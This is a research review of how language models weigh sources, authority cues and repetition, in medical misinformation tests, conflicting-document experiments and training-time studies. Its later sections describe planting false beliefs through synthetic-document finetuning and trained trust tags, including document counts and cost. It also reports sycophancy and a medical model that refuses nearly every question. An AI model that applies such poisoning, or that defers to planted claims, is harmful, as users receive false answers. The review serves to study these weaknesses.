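One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms, and several models accepted the advice. Girish Nadkarni, one of the study's leaders, warned in HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* that following it instead of going to an emergency room could be fatal.

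Most reports say that the team tested 20 models, although Mount Sinai's announcement mentions only nine. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* explains that the team presented each case once in neutral wording and ten more times, each with a different fallacy, such as an appeal to popularity. Science-Based Medicine adds that each model was asked two questions, whether the text contained false information and whether it contained a fallacy. Multiplying 158,000 neutral prompts by eleven wordings and two questions gives about 3.48 million prompts, which is consistent with the reported figure of more than 3.4 million.

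| Material and wording | False claims accepted |
|---|---|
| All material, neutral wording | 31.7% |
| Hospital notes, neutral wording | 46.1% |
| Reddit myths, neutral wording | 8.9% |
| All material, many people support the claim | 11.9% |
| All material, a senior clinician endorses the claim | 35% |
| All material, ignoring the claim could have serious consequences | 34% |

Eyal Klang, another leader of the study, said in Mount Sinai's announcement that a claim's wording matters more to these models than its accuracy. The large gap between hospital notes and Reddit doesn't establish this, because the two sets contained different claims. The team invented the false advice in the notes, while the Reddit set consisted of common myths. Many websites debunk such myths, so models could have learned in training that they are false. Training would have helped less with invented advice.

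News reports have obscured this difference. Science-Based Medicine says the same claims appeared in both formats, and Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, says they were the same or similar. Mount Sinai's description of the material supports neither account. To isolate the effect of style, the team would have had to put the invented advice into Reddit posts and the myths into discharge notes.

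With no other information, a model should give more weight to a recommendation in a hospital discharge note than to one on Reddit, because the first normally comes from a clinician who has seen the patient, while anyone can post on Reddit. Accepting the milk advice is harder to defend, because a model with medical knowledge should recognise that bleeding needs urgent care. But without true recommendations for comparison, the acceptance rates can't show whether a model trusted notes too much or agreed with almost everything it read.

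The appeals are a better test of authority, since the same false claims appeared with and without them. A senior clinician's endorsement raised acceptance from about 32% to 35%. Science-Based Medicine calls this effect dramatic in one passage and very slight in another. At 3 points, "slight" is more accurate. Warning of serious consequences had a similar effect. The other eight appeals either lowered acceptance or made no difference, and the appeal to popularity lowered it by almost 20 points.

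The appeals may have signalled to the models that something was wrong, since citing the support of "many people" suggests that a claim lacks better evidence. Every model correctly identified more than 80% of the prompts that contained fallacies. However, the models also reported fallacies in as many as 62% of the neutral prompts, so part of this success came from a general tendency to report fallacies.

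Even the 3-point increase may not be entirely due to the clinician's authority. In the examples that Science-Based Medicine gives, the neutral prompt asks whether the recommendation contains anything medically incorrect, while the one with the clinician asks whether the statement is correct. The first wording steers the model towards looking for errors and the second towards agreeing, so this difference alone could have raised acceptance slightly.

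It is also unclear whose authority the prompt invoked. Science-Based Medicine and Dennstädt quote versions in which an unnamed clinician endorses the claim. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) quotes a version in which the user claims to be the senior clinician. Agreement with that version could reflect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rather than trust in a source.

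Acceptance rates varied far more between models than between the neutral wording and the framings with a clinician or a warning. Gemma 3 4B accepted 63.6% of the false claims, while GPT-4o, a 2024 model, accepted 10.6%. Models with additional medical training often did worse than general ones. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost every question, so a low acceptance rate does not by itself show that a model can recognise false claims.

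### Misleading statements attributed to Nature

Naming a famous journal can also mislead a model when the information attributed to the journal is true. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took factual questions that a model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts and asked them again after showing it information about a plausible wrong answer. In one type of test, they attributed accurate but irrelevant information to one of three sources: an anonymous post on a conspiracy forum, a popular technology blog, or "a biography published in the journal Nature and verified documents".

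In one of their examples, a model was asked which song by the French duo AIR featured in the film *10 Things I Hate About You*. It usually answered correctly with "Sexy Boy". The team then told it that, according to the biography in *Nature*, another AIR song, "Kelly Watch the Stars", had not won a Grammy. The model changed its answer to "Kelly Watch the Stars", although the statement had nothing to do with the film.

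The four models tested were Qwen2.5 32B, OLMo 2 32B and two versions of Qwen3 30B, one of them trained to reason before answering. Xu and colleagues also measured how well each model knew related facts, such as whether a song belonged to a particular album. In the source tests, accuracy fell by 19% to 24% on the questions where this knowledge was weakest, but by 12% to 15% where it was strongest. This resembles the finding that people rely more on cues when they know little about a subject. However, the questions in the stronger group tended to involve easier and better-known facts.

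Accuracy fell further when the information came from the blog or *Nature*, the two more credible sources, than when it came from the forum. Xu and colleagues describe this result for those two sources together, so it isn't evidence that the journal misled the model more than the blog did.

The prompts also differed in more than the source's name. The forum prompt described a user who had given no sources, whereas the *Nature* prompt described documents that provided a detailed account. These descriptions gave the model explicit reasons to discount the forum and use *Nature*. Placing a statement directly before a question also implies that it is relevant, and relevance was the feature that influenced models most in ConflictingQA. The experiment may show that a credible source makes a distraction harder to ignore, but it doesn't show that models believe false claims because *Nature* published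 them.

Reasoning step by step before answering made the standard version of Qwen3 more vulnerable. On the questions where its related knowledge was strongest, its loss of accuracy in the source tests grew from 14.6% to 33.9%. Asking it to reconsider its first answer instead reduced the loss to 9.8%.

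## Which source a model believes when documents disagree

A web search often returns documents that contradict each other, and a model that has to give one answer must favour one of them. If nothing it learned in training settles the matter, the names of the sources may be its only basis for choosing. In experiments, models favour official sources over individuals. Their choice also depends on how often a claim appears, where it appears and how popular its source is, but they make little use of how reliable the source is.

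### Governments, newspapers and strangers

Schuster and colleagues built 7,440 conflicts around 373 fictional people, places, products and other entities. In each one, two tables described the same entity but differed in a single detail. For example, a table from the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" gave Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986, while a rival table gave 14 August 1987. The model had to choose between the two answers. Source preference is again the change in an answer's probability when the sources are named:

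source preference = P(A | with sources) − P(A | without sources)

Suppose the registry supports answer A, and the model tends to favour whichever table comes first. It might then give these probabilities:

| Position of the registry's table | P(A) without sources | P(A) with sources | Source preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Second | 35% | 55% | 20 points |

The average preference for the registry is 15 points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes the effect of position and any bias toward one of the dates.

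All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one labelled "No source available". When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 ranked governments and newspapers above social media users and other named individuals. The models' combined rankings put governments first, newspapers second and individuals last. Rewording the prompt did not change this order.

The ranking does not show how large the preferences were, and they could be small. Gemma 3 4B preferred a government agency to "No source available" by 29.6 points, but preferred it to a social media user by only 3.4. For this model, having a source mattered far more than which source it was. The wording of the "No source available" label also contributed, because preferences for named sources weakened when the team left the other table's source blank.

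All the models tended to favour newspapers with higher circulation and social media users with more followers. To check whether the models were just responding to large numbers, the team relabelled the circulation figures as article ID numbers, and the preference disappeared.

Academic titles had only a weak effect. Most models slightly preferred "Prof. Evan Mason" to "Mr. Jared Baker", and they also slightly preferred women, older people and local newspapers. A speaker's standing mattered a great deal in a medical experiment. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three small models wrong hints from people with different levels of expertise, and the models followed the hints more as the expertise rose. The effects may differ because a doctor's training is relevant to a medical question, while a professorship is not relevant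 to a question about Sarah Kim's birthday.

Models also rarely indicated that they couldn't tell which table was right. Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" and named no sources, so nothing in the prompt could settle the question. Nine of the 13 models still gave that option an average probability of 20% or less.

### Copies that outweigh the source

The models' preference for government sources was easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a rival claim from social media, which they presented in three ways. The table below shows how far each presentation moved the models' preferences, on average, compared with a single social media table.

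| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 points |

With two tables from different users, every model switched to the social media claim. Independent agreement between two people could justify the switch, but the models mostly stayed with the government when a single table conveyed the same agreement by naming both users above it. Pasting in one user's table twice added no evidence, yet it had almost as much effect as adding a second user. The models responded to the number of copies and paid little attention to how many people were behind them.

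Repeating a claim that had no source also made models more likely to accept it, enough to reverse their usual preference for claims with a named source. People make a similar mistake, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. They rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before.

Telling the models about the problem helped only a little. The team instructed them to assess each source's credibility and warned them that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This strengthened the models' original preferences, but in most cases not enough to restore the original order.

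### Training a model to ignore copies

Schuster and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of repetition by further training. They kept one copy of Gemma 3 4B unchanged as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, on 1,500 conflicts. The student saw each conflict both with and without a repeated table, and the training pushed its answers in both cases towards the teacher's answer to the version without repetition. It did this by minimising:

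loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition ‖ student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition ‖ student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The first term keeps the student's ordinary source preferences close to the teacher's. The second penalises the student whenever a repeated table changes its answer. A short final round of training used only the first term, to preserve the original preferences further.

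The student model trained on newspapers and individuals as sources, and the team tested it on governments and social media users, which it had not seen in training. They also prompted it to consider credibility, so the results below reflect both the training and the prompt.

| Conflict | Effect of repetition before | Effect of repetition after | Preference for government before | Preference for government after |
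|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 points | 9.55 points | 29.6 points | 21.5 points |
| Government against social media | 33.2 points | 7.2 points | 3.4 points | 9.1 points |

The effect of repetition fell by 79.2% in the first comparison and 78.3% in the second. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference in the first comparison, while its preference for government sources nearly tripled in the second. That increase may be welcome, but it means the method did not simply preserve the model's earlier judgements.

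The remedy works in principle, but Schuster and colleagues tried it on only one small model. In their test, deleting duplicate tables would have solved the problem without training. Copies are much harder to find on real web pages, which reword each other's claims, and the researchers don't know whether their method would work there.

### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) used sources whose quality is easier to judge than an invented agency's. They had GPT-4o write documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of seven sources, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to a fan fiction site. In one pair, the encyclopaedia gave an agency's annual budget as $11 billion, while a character in the fan fiction recalled reading that it was $9.5 billion.

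Every document had a web address or other source label, and the prompt told models to discard untrustworthy documents. The models faced three tasks. In the first, only an untrustworthy document contained the answer, so the model was supposed to say it didn't know. In the second, a trustworthy and an untrustworthy document contradicted each other. In the third, the model had to summarise a topic without using facts found only in the untrustworthy document. The table gives error rates for an anonymous, conspiratorial text, which was paired with *Britannica* in the second and third tasks.

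| Model | Repeated the bad source when it was the only one | Failed to give *Britannica*'s answer | Used the bad source in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 11.2% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 2.7% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | 99.7% | 2.7% | 26.8% |
| o3 | 100.0% | 1.8% | 42.2% |

The better models could tell the two sources apart. The second column of figures shows that they nearly always chose *Britannica* when they had to choose. But despite the warning, the same models repeated the conspiratorial text when nothing contradicted it. Every model included some untrustworthy material in its summaries.

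Ahdritz and Kleiman also found that all the models could correctly identify the better sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro once wrote in its reasoning that a fan fiction story was "not a factual source", but it gradually stopped taking this into account and named the story's invented grant programme in its summary. They conclude that reasoning before answering helps models act on their judgements about sources. Their results on contradictions support this, but in the summaries, o3 reasoned before answering and still used the conspiratorial text twice as often as GPT-4o, which did not reason.

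The scoring makes some models look worse than they were. In a version with real news articles, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to give the reliable article's answer 24% of the time, but it answered "I don't know" in 22% of cases, so it seldom chose the unreliable article. The researchers had inserted the disputed details, such as the colour of Colin Powell's shirt. Declining to answer was overcautious, since one article came from Reuters, but it's a much smaller fault than believing the unreliable article. All of these models are also much less capable than those available in late 2026.

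*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* measured more finely how much models use a source's reliability. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a real news site had given a certain figure, and asked for its updated answer. The figure was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three, and the 132 sites varied separately in reliability and popularity. Over almost 670,000 trials, the correlation between a site's reliability and how far the model moved its answer was 0.03. The correlation for popularity was higher, at 0.07, but both were very weak.

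Larger and newer models judged claims better but showed no improvement in judging sources. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers when a site contradicted them, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the model's shifts was 0.032 for GPT-5, about the same as the 0.026 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The correlations given earlier show that the models misjudged the sites and also failed to act fully on their own judgements. Those correlations come from a version of the test in which the models rated each site before answering again. In this version, the correlation between reliability and the models' shifts was 0.089, which is still very weak but higher than the usual 0.03. This suggests that asking for a rating makes a model use a little more of what it knows.

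The correlation of 0.46 between the models' shifts and their own site ratings probably overstates how much their assessment of a site affects how far they shift. The models could see a site's claim when they rated the site, so an implausible figure could have both lowered the rating and reduced the shift. Collecting the ratings before showing the claim would be a cleaner test.

The team repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, presenting the claim as something a web search had confirmed or as a retrieved snippet. The results were similar, so the earlier objection that a model might reasonably distrust a user's hearsay does not explain the original result.

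Other studies have found gaps between what models say about sources and what they do. When Schuster and colleagues asked their models which of two sources was more credible, the answers usually agreed with the models' choices between tables and showed stronger preferences. But in 38 of 195 comparisons, a model named one source as more credible and significantly favoured the other in practice. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but left predictions to the algorithm even when the humans had performed better. Most of those results come from mid-2024 models, and the smaller models were more inconsistent.

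### Dates, positions and forecasts

A more recent document may be right because the facts have changed, so it makes sense for models to consider dates. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) compared recency with stated reliability. They gave seven small models a series of 16 readings of an unspecified risk and a written summary that pointed the other way, then asked them to predict whether the next value would be high or low. In some tests, the more recent source was always right. In others, both sources covered the same period, and the one with no sign of damage was right. The team marked a summary as unreliable by stating that its observations were incomplete or corrupted, and a series by deleting half its readings.

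Models followed recency more consistently than reliability, but the comparison is not quite fair. The latest evidence is the most useful for predicting the next reading, and a series with half its readings missing still has eight, which may show a clear trend. The experiment counted trusting those eight readings as a mistake, although it was not obviously one.

The effect of position is harder to justify. Nearly all the models did better when the correct source came last in the prompt, although its position carried no information. So a search engine could influence a model's answer by how it orders pages, as well as by which pages it returns.

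Carletti and colleagues found the largest errors when they added a forecast from an outside tool. According to the prompt, the tool had analysed the same observations the model could see, but its forecast always contradicted them. The Qwen3 models and Gemma 2 9B often got almost every answer wrong when the observations came before the forecast. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B were much less affected. The models that did badly deferred to the forecast even when the observations were enough to get the answer right. Some deference is reasonable, since a real forecasting tool might well be better than a small language model at reading a trend.

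A label can also change which documents a model cites. In the doctoral thesis *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, Abolghasemi (2026) labelled search results as written by a human or by AI. In one test, only an AI-written document contained the answer. GPT-4 cited it for 64.6% of questions when the labels were correct and for 72.2% when they were swapped, so that it was labelled as human-written. The document's text, including the answer, was the same in both cases. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B also preferred documents labelled as human-written, but all three models are now old.

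### Documents, users and what the model already knows

A document may also contradict the user or something the model learned in training. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied all three sources together. They gave 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families multiple-choice questions on common sense and mathematics. Before each question, they sometimes added a correct or incorrect statement from a user, a document or both. They then estimated how much each source affected the odds of a correct answer.

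Documents had more influence than users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset. The gap was modest, with an average ratio of user to document influence of 0.895. It almost disappeared when the statements were more detailed and suited to the question. The preference for documents grew with the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In the Llama models, the ratio fell from 1.19, which favors users, to 0.85.

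The larger problem was that most models deferred to both. When a source contradicted a correct answer, the models kept that answer only 31% to 41% of the time on average, depending on the source and the dataset. When the model was wrong and the source was right, they accepted the correction more often, 78% to 90% of the time, so they did distinguish good information from bad to some extent.

Training on a mixture of helpful and misleading statements made the models more resistant to the misleading ones. Qwen3 8B kept 67% of its correct answers, up from 18%. But it also accepted only 65% of corrections, down from 92%, so part of the improvement came from changing its answers less often, whether or not the statement was right. The overall effect depends on how often the documents are wrong, and a model that reads mostly sound documents could make more errors than before.

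*LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite ranking. The six models it tested favoured information from the user over information from a database, even when the user was wrong. The two results need not conflict, since the models and tasks differed, and 15 of the 54 combinations in the larger study did not favour documents either. Together, the results don't support assuming a fixed order between users and documents.

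The word "verified" may matter more than either. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly and added the note "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by a wrong answer. The note overturned 45% to 88% of the correct answers in seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20. When they varied the wording in the five models with public weights, hedged suggestions overturned the fewest answers and the "verified" note the most, so the presence of a wrong answer in the prompt doesn't explain the whole effect.

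Most models were less likely to adopt the same wrong answer when a user claiming to be an expert endorsed it. OLMo-2 responded about equally to both sources, and neither made Gemini-3.1-Pro, a current model, more likely to give the wrong answer.

Kumar and Chopra also looked for the cause inside the models. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. They averaged the activations for prompts with a source's endorsement and subtracted the average for prompts without one, which gave them a "source direction". They found a "user direction" in the same way. They could then remove either one from the activations (h) while the model was running:

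new activations = h − (h · v)v

In Qwen3.5 27B, removing the source direction reduced agreement with wrong sources by 69.6 percentage points and agreement with wrong users by only 16.8. Removing the user direction reduced agreement with wrong sources by only 10.8 points and agreement with wrong users by 41.6. Two other models showed the same pattern. Training a model not to flatter its users may therefore leave its deference to documents largely unchanged.

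### Too much authority, or the wrong cues

The best evidence from sources with a known record points away from too much trust in authority, although the "verified" note looks like a clear case of it. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, six models read 20 weeks of river forecasts by two villagers. One villager had been right 18 times and the other 10 times, no better than a coin toss. The models then judged how likely a new forecast from each villager was to be true.

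Bayes' rule gives a benchmark. If the forecast starts at 50%, the first villager's word should raise it to 90% and the second's should leave it at 50%, a gap of 40 points. A cautious reader who allowed for luck in such a short record would have a gap of about 36. The models' gaps were:

| Model | Gap between the two villagers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 41.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 points |
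| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 points |

Under this assumption about the starting point, two models gave the forecaster's record roughly the weight it deserved and the other four gave it too little. Five of the six trusted the better forecaster 18 to 30 points more about other natural causes, such as whether goat pens had caused a fever, but the gain was less than 6 points for claims that spirits were responsible. When the forecaster credited a river spirit for the accurate forecasts, every model trusted the forecaster less about natural causes too, although the record was identical.

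In another experiment in the same study, people and models rated the credibility of meaningless New Age statements attributed to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. People found the physicist more credible, by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale. The models favoured the spiritual leader in ten of twelve test conditions and never clearly favoured the physicist. When the statements were rewritten in equally meaningless physics jargon, the models favoured the physicist in ten of the twelve conditions. The result is tentative because the experiment used only two statements of each kind, but it suggests that models' ratings depend more on whether the speaker suits the vocabulary than on whether the speaker is an authority.

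The main problem is therefore which cues models use, and giving too much weight to authority is only one form of it. Models underuse evidence of accuracy, such as a news site's reputation or a record of forecasts. They respond strongly to cues that are easy to add, including a second copy of a claim, a large follower count and the word "verified". When they do defer too much, as with the "verified" note, they accept a claim of reliability without checking it.

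A forged impact factor is also an unchecked claim of reliability, so it might work similarly. But none of these experiments gave a model two contradictory papers with different scholarly markers. If the results carry over to such papers, someone promoting a false finding might gain more from posting it twice than from attributing it to a better journal.

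## Whether models learn more from authoritative-looking text in training

In the experiments so far, the model read the documents while answering. Signs of authority could also affect how much a model learns from a text in training. Small models seem to learn a little more from formal prose than from casual, and they can learn to favour particular sources. But in a large test on one false claim at a time, famous names added nothing, and clear, consistent repetition mattered more.

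### How prediction can reward trust

During training, a number called the loss measures each error in predicting the next word:

loss = −ln P(correct next word)

Suppose a journal article and a forum post give different boiling points for a solvent, and 50 other texts also mention the boiling point. A model that favours the article might assign 80% probability to the article's figure and 20% to the post's. Its loss is then 0.22 wherever the article's figure appears and 1.61 wherever the post's does. If all 50 other texts agree with the article, this model's total loss is about 69 lower than that of a model that favours the post by the same margin.

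Over thousands of disagreements between journal articles and posts, a model would predict better if it learned more from texts that look like journal articles. But ordinary training doesn't directly reward learning more from those texts. Each step improves the model's predictions of the current text, whether that is an article or a post, regardless of whether the change will help with later texts. Only experiments can show whether models come to learn more from article-like texts anyway.

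The argument also depends on agreement between texts, which is not the same as truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then compared the probability of the correct solution with that of every wrong solution the error generator could have produced:

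share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution)]

A model that only reproduced training frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, and smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution. When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule, models of every size scored between 43.5% and 48.8%, slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were shorter.

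The correct solution, which scored 55.6%, did beat a different false rule that corrupted only one step of the working, so an error can lose even when it is consistent. Still, the results suggest that prediction removes scattered mistakes more easily than a set of false papers that agree with one another.

### Two versions of the same life

When two versions of a fact are equally common and neither looks more reliable, models learn both about equally well. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes further training of GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 1B, OPT 2.7B and Qwen3 4B on contradictory facts. After this training, the average probabilities of the two versions differed by at most two percentage points in each model.

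Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether a text's style could tip this balance. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two contradictory sets of details: birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. One version might appear in the style of a scientific report and the other in the style of a novel. They trained LLaMA-2 7B, a model from 2023, on five texts of each version, then compared the probabilities it gave to short test statements:

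preference score = test statements where P(version A) > P(version B) ÷ all test statements

A score of 50% means no preference. The last column averages the four details other than the birth date.

| Version A | Version B | Preference for A | Birth date only | Other four details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| Scientific report | Social media | 59.1% | 76.0% | 55.0% |
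| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9% | 80.1% | 59.9% |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7% | 77.6% | 56.5% |
| Social media | Novel | 50.2% | 52.9% | 49.5% |
| Good spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% | 55.7% |

The model had a weak preference for scientific reports over novels and social media, but none over newspapers. The score counts which version received more probability, not by how much, so a reader who considered scientific reports even slightly more reliable than novels could score 100% by choosing the report every time.

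Much of the effect came from birth dates, which is odd if the model simply trusted one style more. To check whether the test's wording was responsible, Li and colleagues rewrote the test statements in the style of a novel. The model still preferred scientific reports to novels on average (64.2%), but the largest effect was now for university majors (80.8%) instead of birth dates. The direction of the preference therefore looks more reliable than its size, which depends on how the test sentences are phrased.

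The model also learned faster from newspaper and scientific styles when nothing contradicted them. Li and colleagues count this as another sign that the model prefers these styles, but formal sentences may be easier to learn from. For example, one of the novel-style texts begins "Once upon a time, specifically on October 22, 1803", where the words around the date don't help to predict it.

In the Pythia family, whose models differ mainly in size, larger models preferred newspapers over social media more strongly. The 6.9-billion-parameter version scored 77.3%. Two Chinese models tested on Chinese texts, DeepSeek 7B and Baichuan 7B, scored 57.2% and 60.1%. All of these models are old and small, so the figures can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in models of late 2026.

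### Creating and reversing a preference

Li and colleagues next tested whether such preferences come from agreement with other texts. They opened each biography with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups, A and B. For some people, they added biographies without a source, most of which supported group A's version. For the rest, the model saw only one biography from each group, so nothing in the texts about those people favoured either version.

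When the extra biographies supported both groups equally, the preference score for the remaining people stayed near 50%. As the balance shifted towards group A, up to nine supporting texts for every one supporting B, the model increasingly chose A's version for these people, even though it had no other evidence about them. It had learned which newspapers usually agreed with the other texts and applied this to new facts.

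The model could also learn a less obvious marker. In another version, every biography cited "Global News", and the groups differed only in whether the volume number was above or below 1,000. The model again came to prefer the group with more support.

The same method changed the model's preference for newspaper style over novels. The preference disappeared when the additional texts supported the two styles equally, and reversed when nine out of ten supported the novels. This result counts against the idea that models prefer formal sentences only because they are easier to learn, since the styles had not changed. It doesn't prove that the original preference arose in this way, because Li and colleagues did not alter the model's original training data.

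Berglund and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, found a similar effect in GPT-3 175B, a much larger model. Two invented sites, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included unsourced descriptions that showed which site was right. For the other 20, the model gave TechNews's answer 98% of the time if that site had always been right, and 92% if it had been right three times in four. These figures don't establish over-trust, because the more reliable site's answer is always the best single guess.

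### Learning from a random tag

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, separated the learning of trust from its later use. They call the effect implicit meta-learning, because the model learns how much to learn from a source without anyone training it specifically to do so. Their main experiment used Pythia 2.8B and facts about real historical figures, whose names they replaced with made-up aliases:

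1. They chose two random six-character strings as tags. Neither had any meaning before the experiment.
2. In the first stage, the model read tagged definitions, such as one stating that "xyz" stood for Cleopatra, together with separate questions and answers about the aliases.
3. The answers always agreed with definitions that had the first tag. If "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answers described a queen.
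4. The answers never agreed with definitions that had the second tag. If "abc" was supposedly Socrates, the answers might place "abc" in the United Kingdom.
5. In the second stage, the model read definitions of new aliases with both tags, this time without questions or answers.
6. The team then asked about the new aliases.

The model answered more questions in line with definitions that had the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage showed which definitions were right, so the model would have done no worse there by ignoring the tags. The first stage had changed how much it learned from definitions with each tag. The effect was small but held over 20 repetitions. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size.

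As the team made the tags less reliable, the gap between them shrank, and it vanished when the tags carried no information. But when a tag was right 95% of the time, the model followed it even when it was wrong. It learned more from a wrong definition with the reliable tag than from a correct one with the unreliable tag, although the questions and answers in the training data showed which was correct. This is close to over-trust, because the tag outweighed direct evidence about the alias.

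The team also tried a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly for the person behind an alias, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one. The team could not explain this result, but perhaps the model had mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag. In a version that combined the two stages, however, the model did better with the reliable tag.

One possible mechanism involves gradients. A gradient is the list of small changes to the model's internal numbers that would most reduce its error on a given text. The team measured how closely the changes for a definition matched those for the questions about the same alias:

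similarity = (definition gradient · question gradient) / (length of definition gradient × length of question gradient)

A value of 1 means the two sets of changes point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. After the first stage, the gradients matched better for definitions with the reliable tag, so learning such a definition also moved the model's answers towards it. The cause is unclear. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers another explanation, that the model infers from its training data which source is reliable.

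The position of a marker also mattered. A model predicts each word from the words before it, so a source's name at the end of a text can't affect how it predicts the claim. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put the tag after the definition, the effect vanished on direct questions about the person's name and weakened on the other questions. Li and colleagues found that a model didn't separate reliable newspapers from the others internally when the newspaper's name came at the end of the text. If this carries over to research papers, a journal name at the top should influence learning more than a reference list at the end.

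Training can also teach a model to accept whatever appears in a particular tag. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on generated documents about thousands of false facts. Before each document they placed a tag containing the fact, and the document always agreed with it. They then put a false fact the model had never seen in the tag and asked the model about it.

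The original model treated tagged false facts as its own knowledge in 9% of responses. The figure rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. Part of the rise came from the model mentioning the tag less often, because answers that followed the false fact but mentioned the tag counted as failures. The trained model was easier to argue out of a false claim than one trained only on documents about that claim. But it had learned to trust the tag itself, even for claims absent from its training.

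### Forty thousand documents with one false claim

All these experiments gave a model some reason to prefer one marker over another. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) instead used synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on generated documents that all make the same claim. The documents included academic papers, news articles and textbook passages. For each of 24 false claims, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

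One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. The trained model applied it in recipes and in code for a smart oven, and often defended it when another model argued against it. Claims that plainly contradict basic science, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, were much less stable.

To test the effect of apparent authority, the team had Claude revise the finished documents in four ways:

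| Change to the documents | Effect on acceptance of the false claim |
|---|---|
| Famous people and institutions replaced the invented ones | No difference |
| Believable but fictional people and institutions replaced them | No difference |
| No affiliations or other signs of credibility remained | No difference |
| Everyday words replaced technical language | Somewhat lower on some tests |

The result for everyday language is hard to interpret because the revision often made documents more generic, so they may have stated the claim less precisely. The fall was also clearest on a test that presented detailed true and false accounts in technical language, which would have been less familiar to a model trained on everyday wording.

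In a separate test, the team started with poor documents and had Claude improve one quality at a time. Making the documents more consistent with the false account, or more direct in stating it, substantially increased acceptance of it. Making them look more realistic had a much smaller effect. The original model, with no special training in spotting fakes, rated many of the documents as obviously machine-generated, yet training on them still changed its answers.

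Acceptance also depended on the number of documents, usually emerging between 2,000 and 10,000, although attackers seeking narrower changes in behaviour have needed far fewer. Writing all 40,000 cost about $80 with one of the cheaper models of the time, so expense is not much of an obstacle, though getting the documents into a developer's training data is a separate problem.

### When the label says the document is false

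Slocum and colleagues also opened every document with a warning that it had been "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer version listed the specific errors. Both warnings reduced acceptance of the most absurd claims, but had little or no effect on plausible ones. When asked about the documents directly, the model easily recognised that the warnings made them untrustworthy, but it still learned plausible claims from them in training.

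Only an instruction to pretend reliably prevented the model from accepting the false claim. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations that began with the false account and an instruction to act as if it were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer accepted the claim. The same instruction was less effective in ordinary documents. The researchers suggest that the conversations changed how the model plays a role but not how it normally answers.

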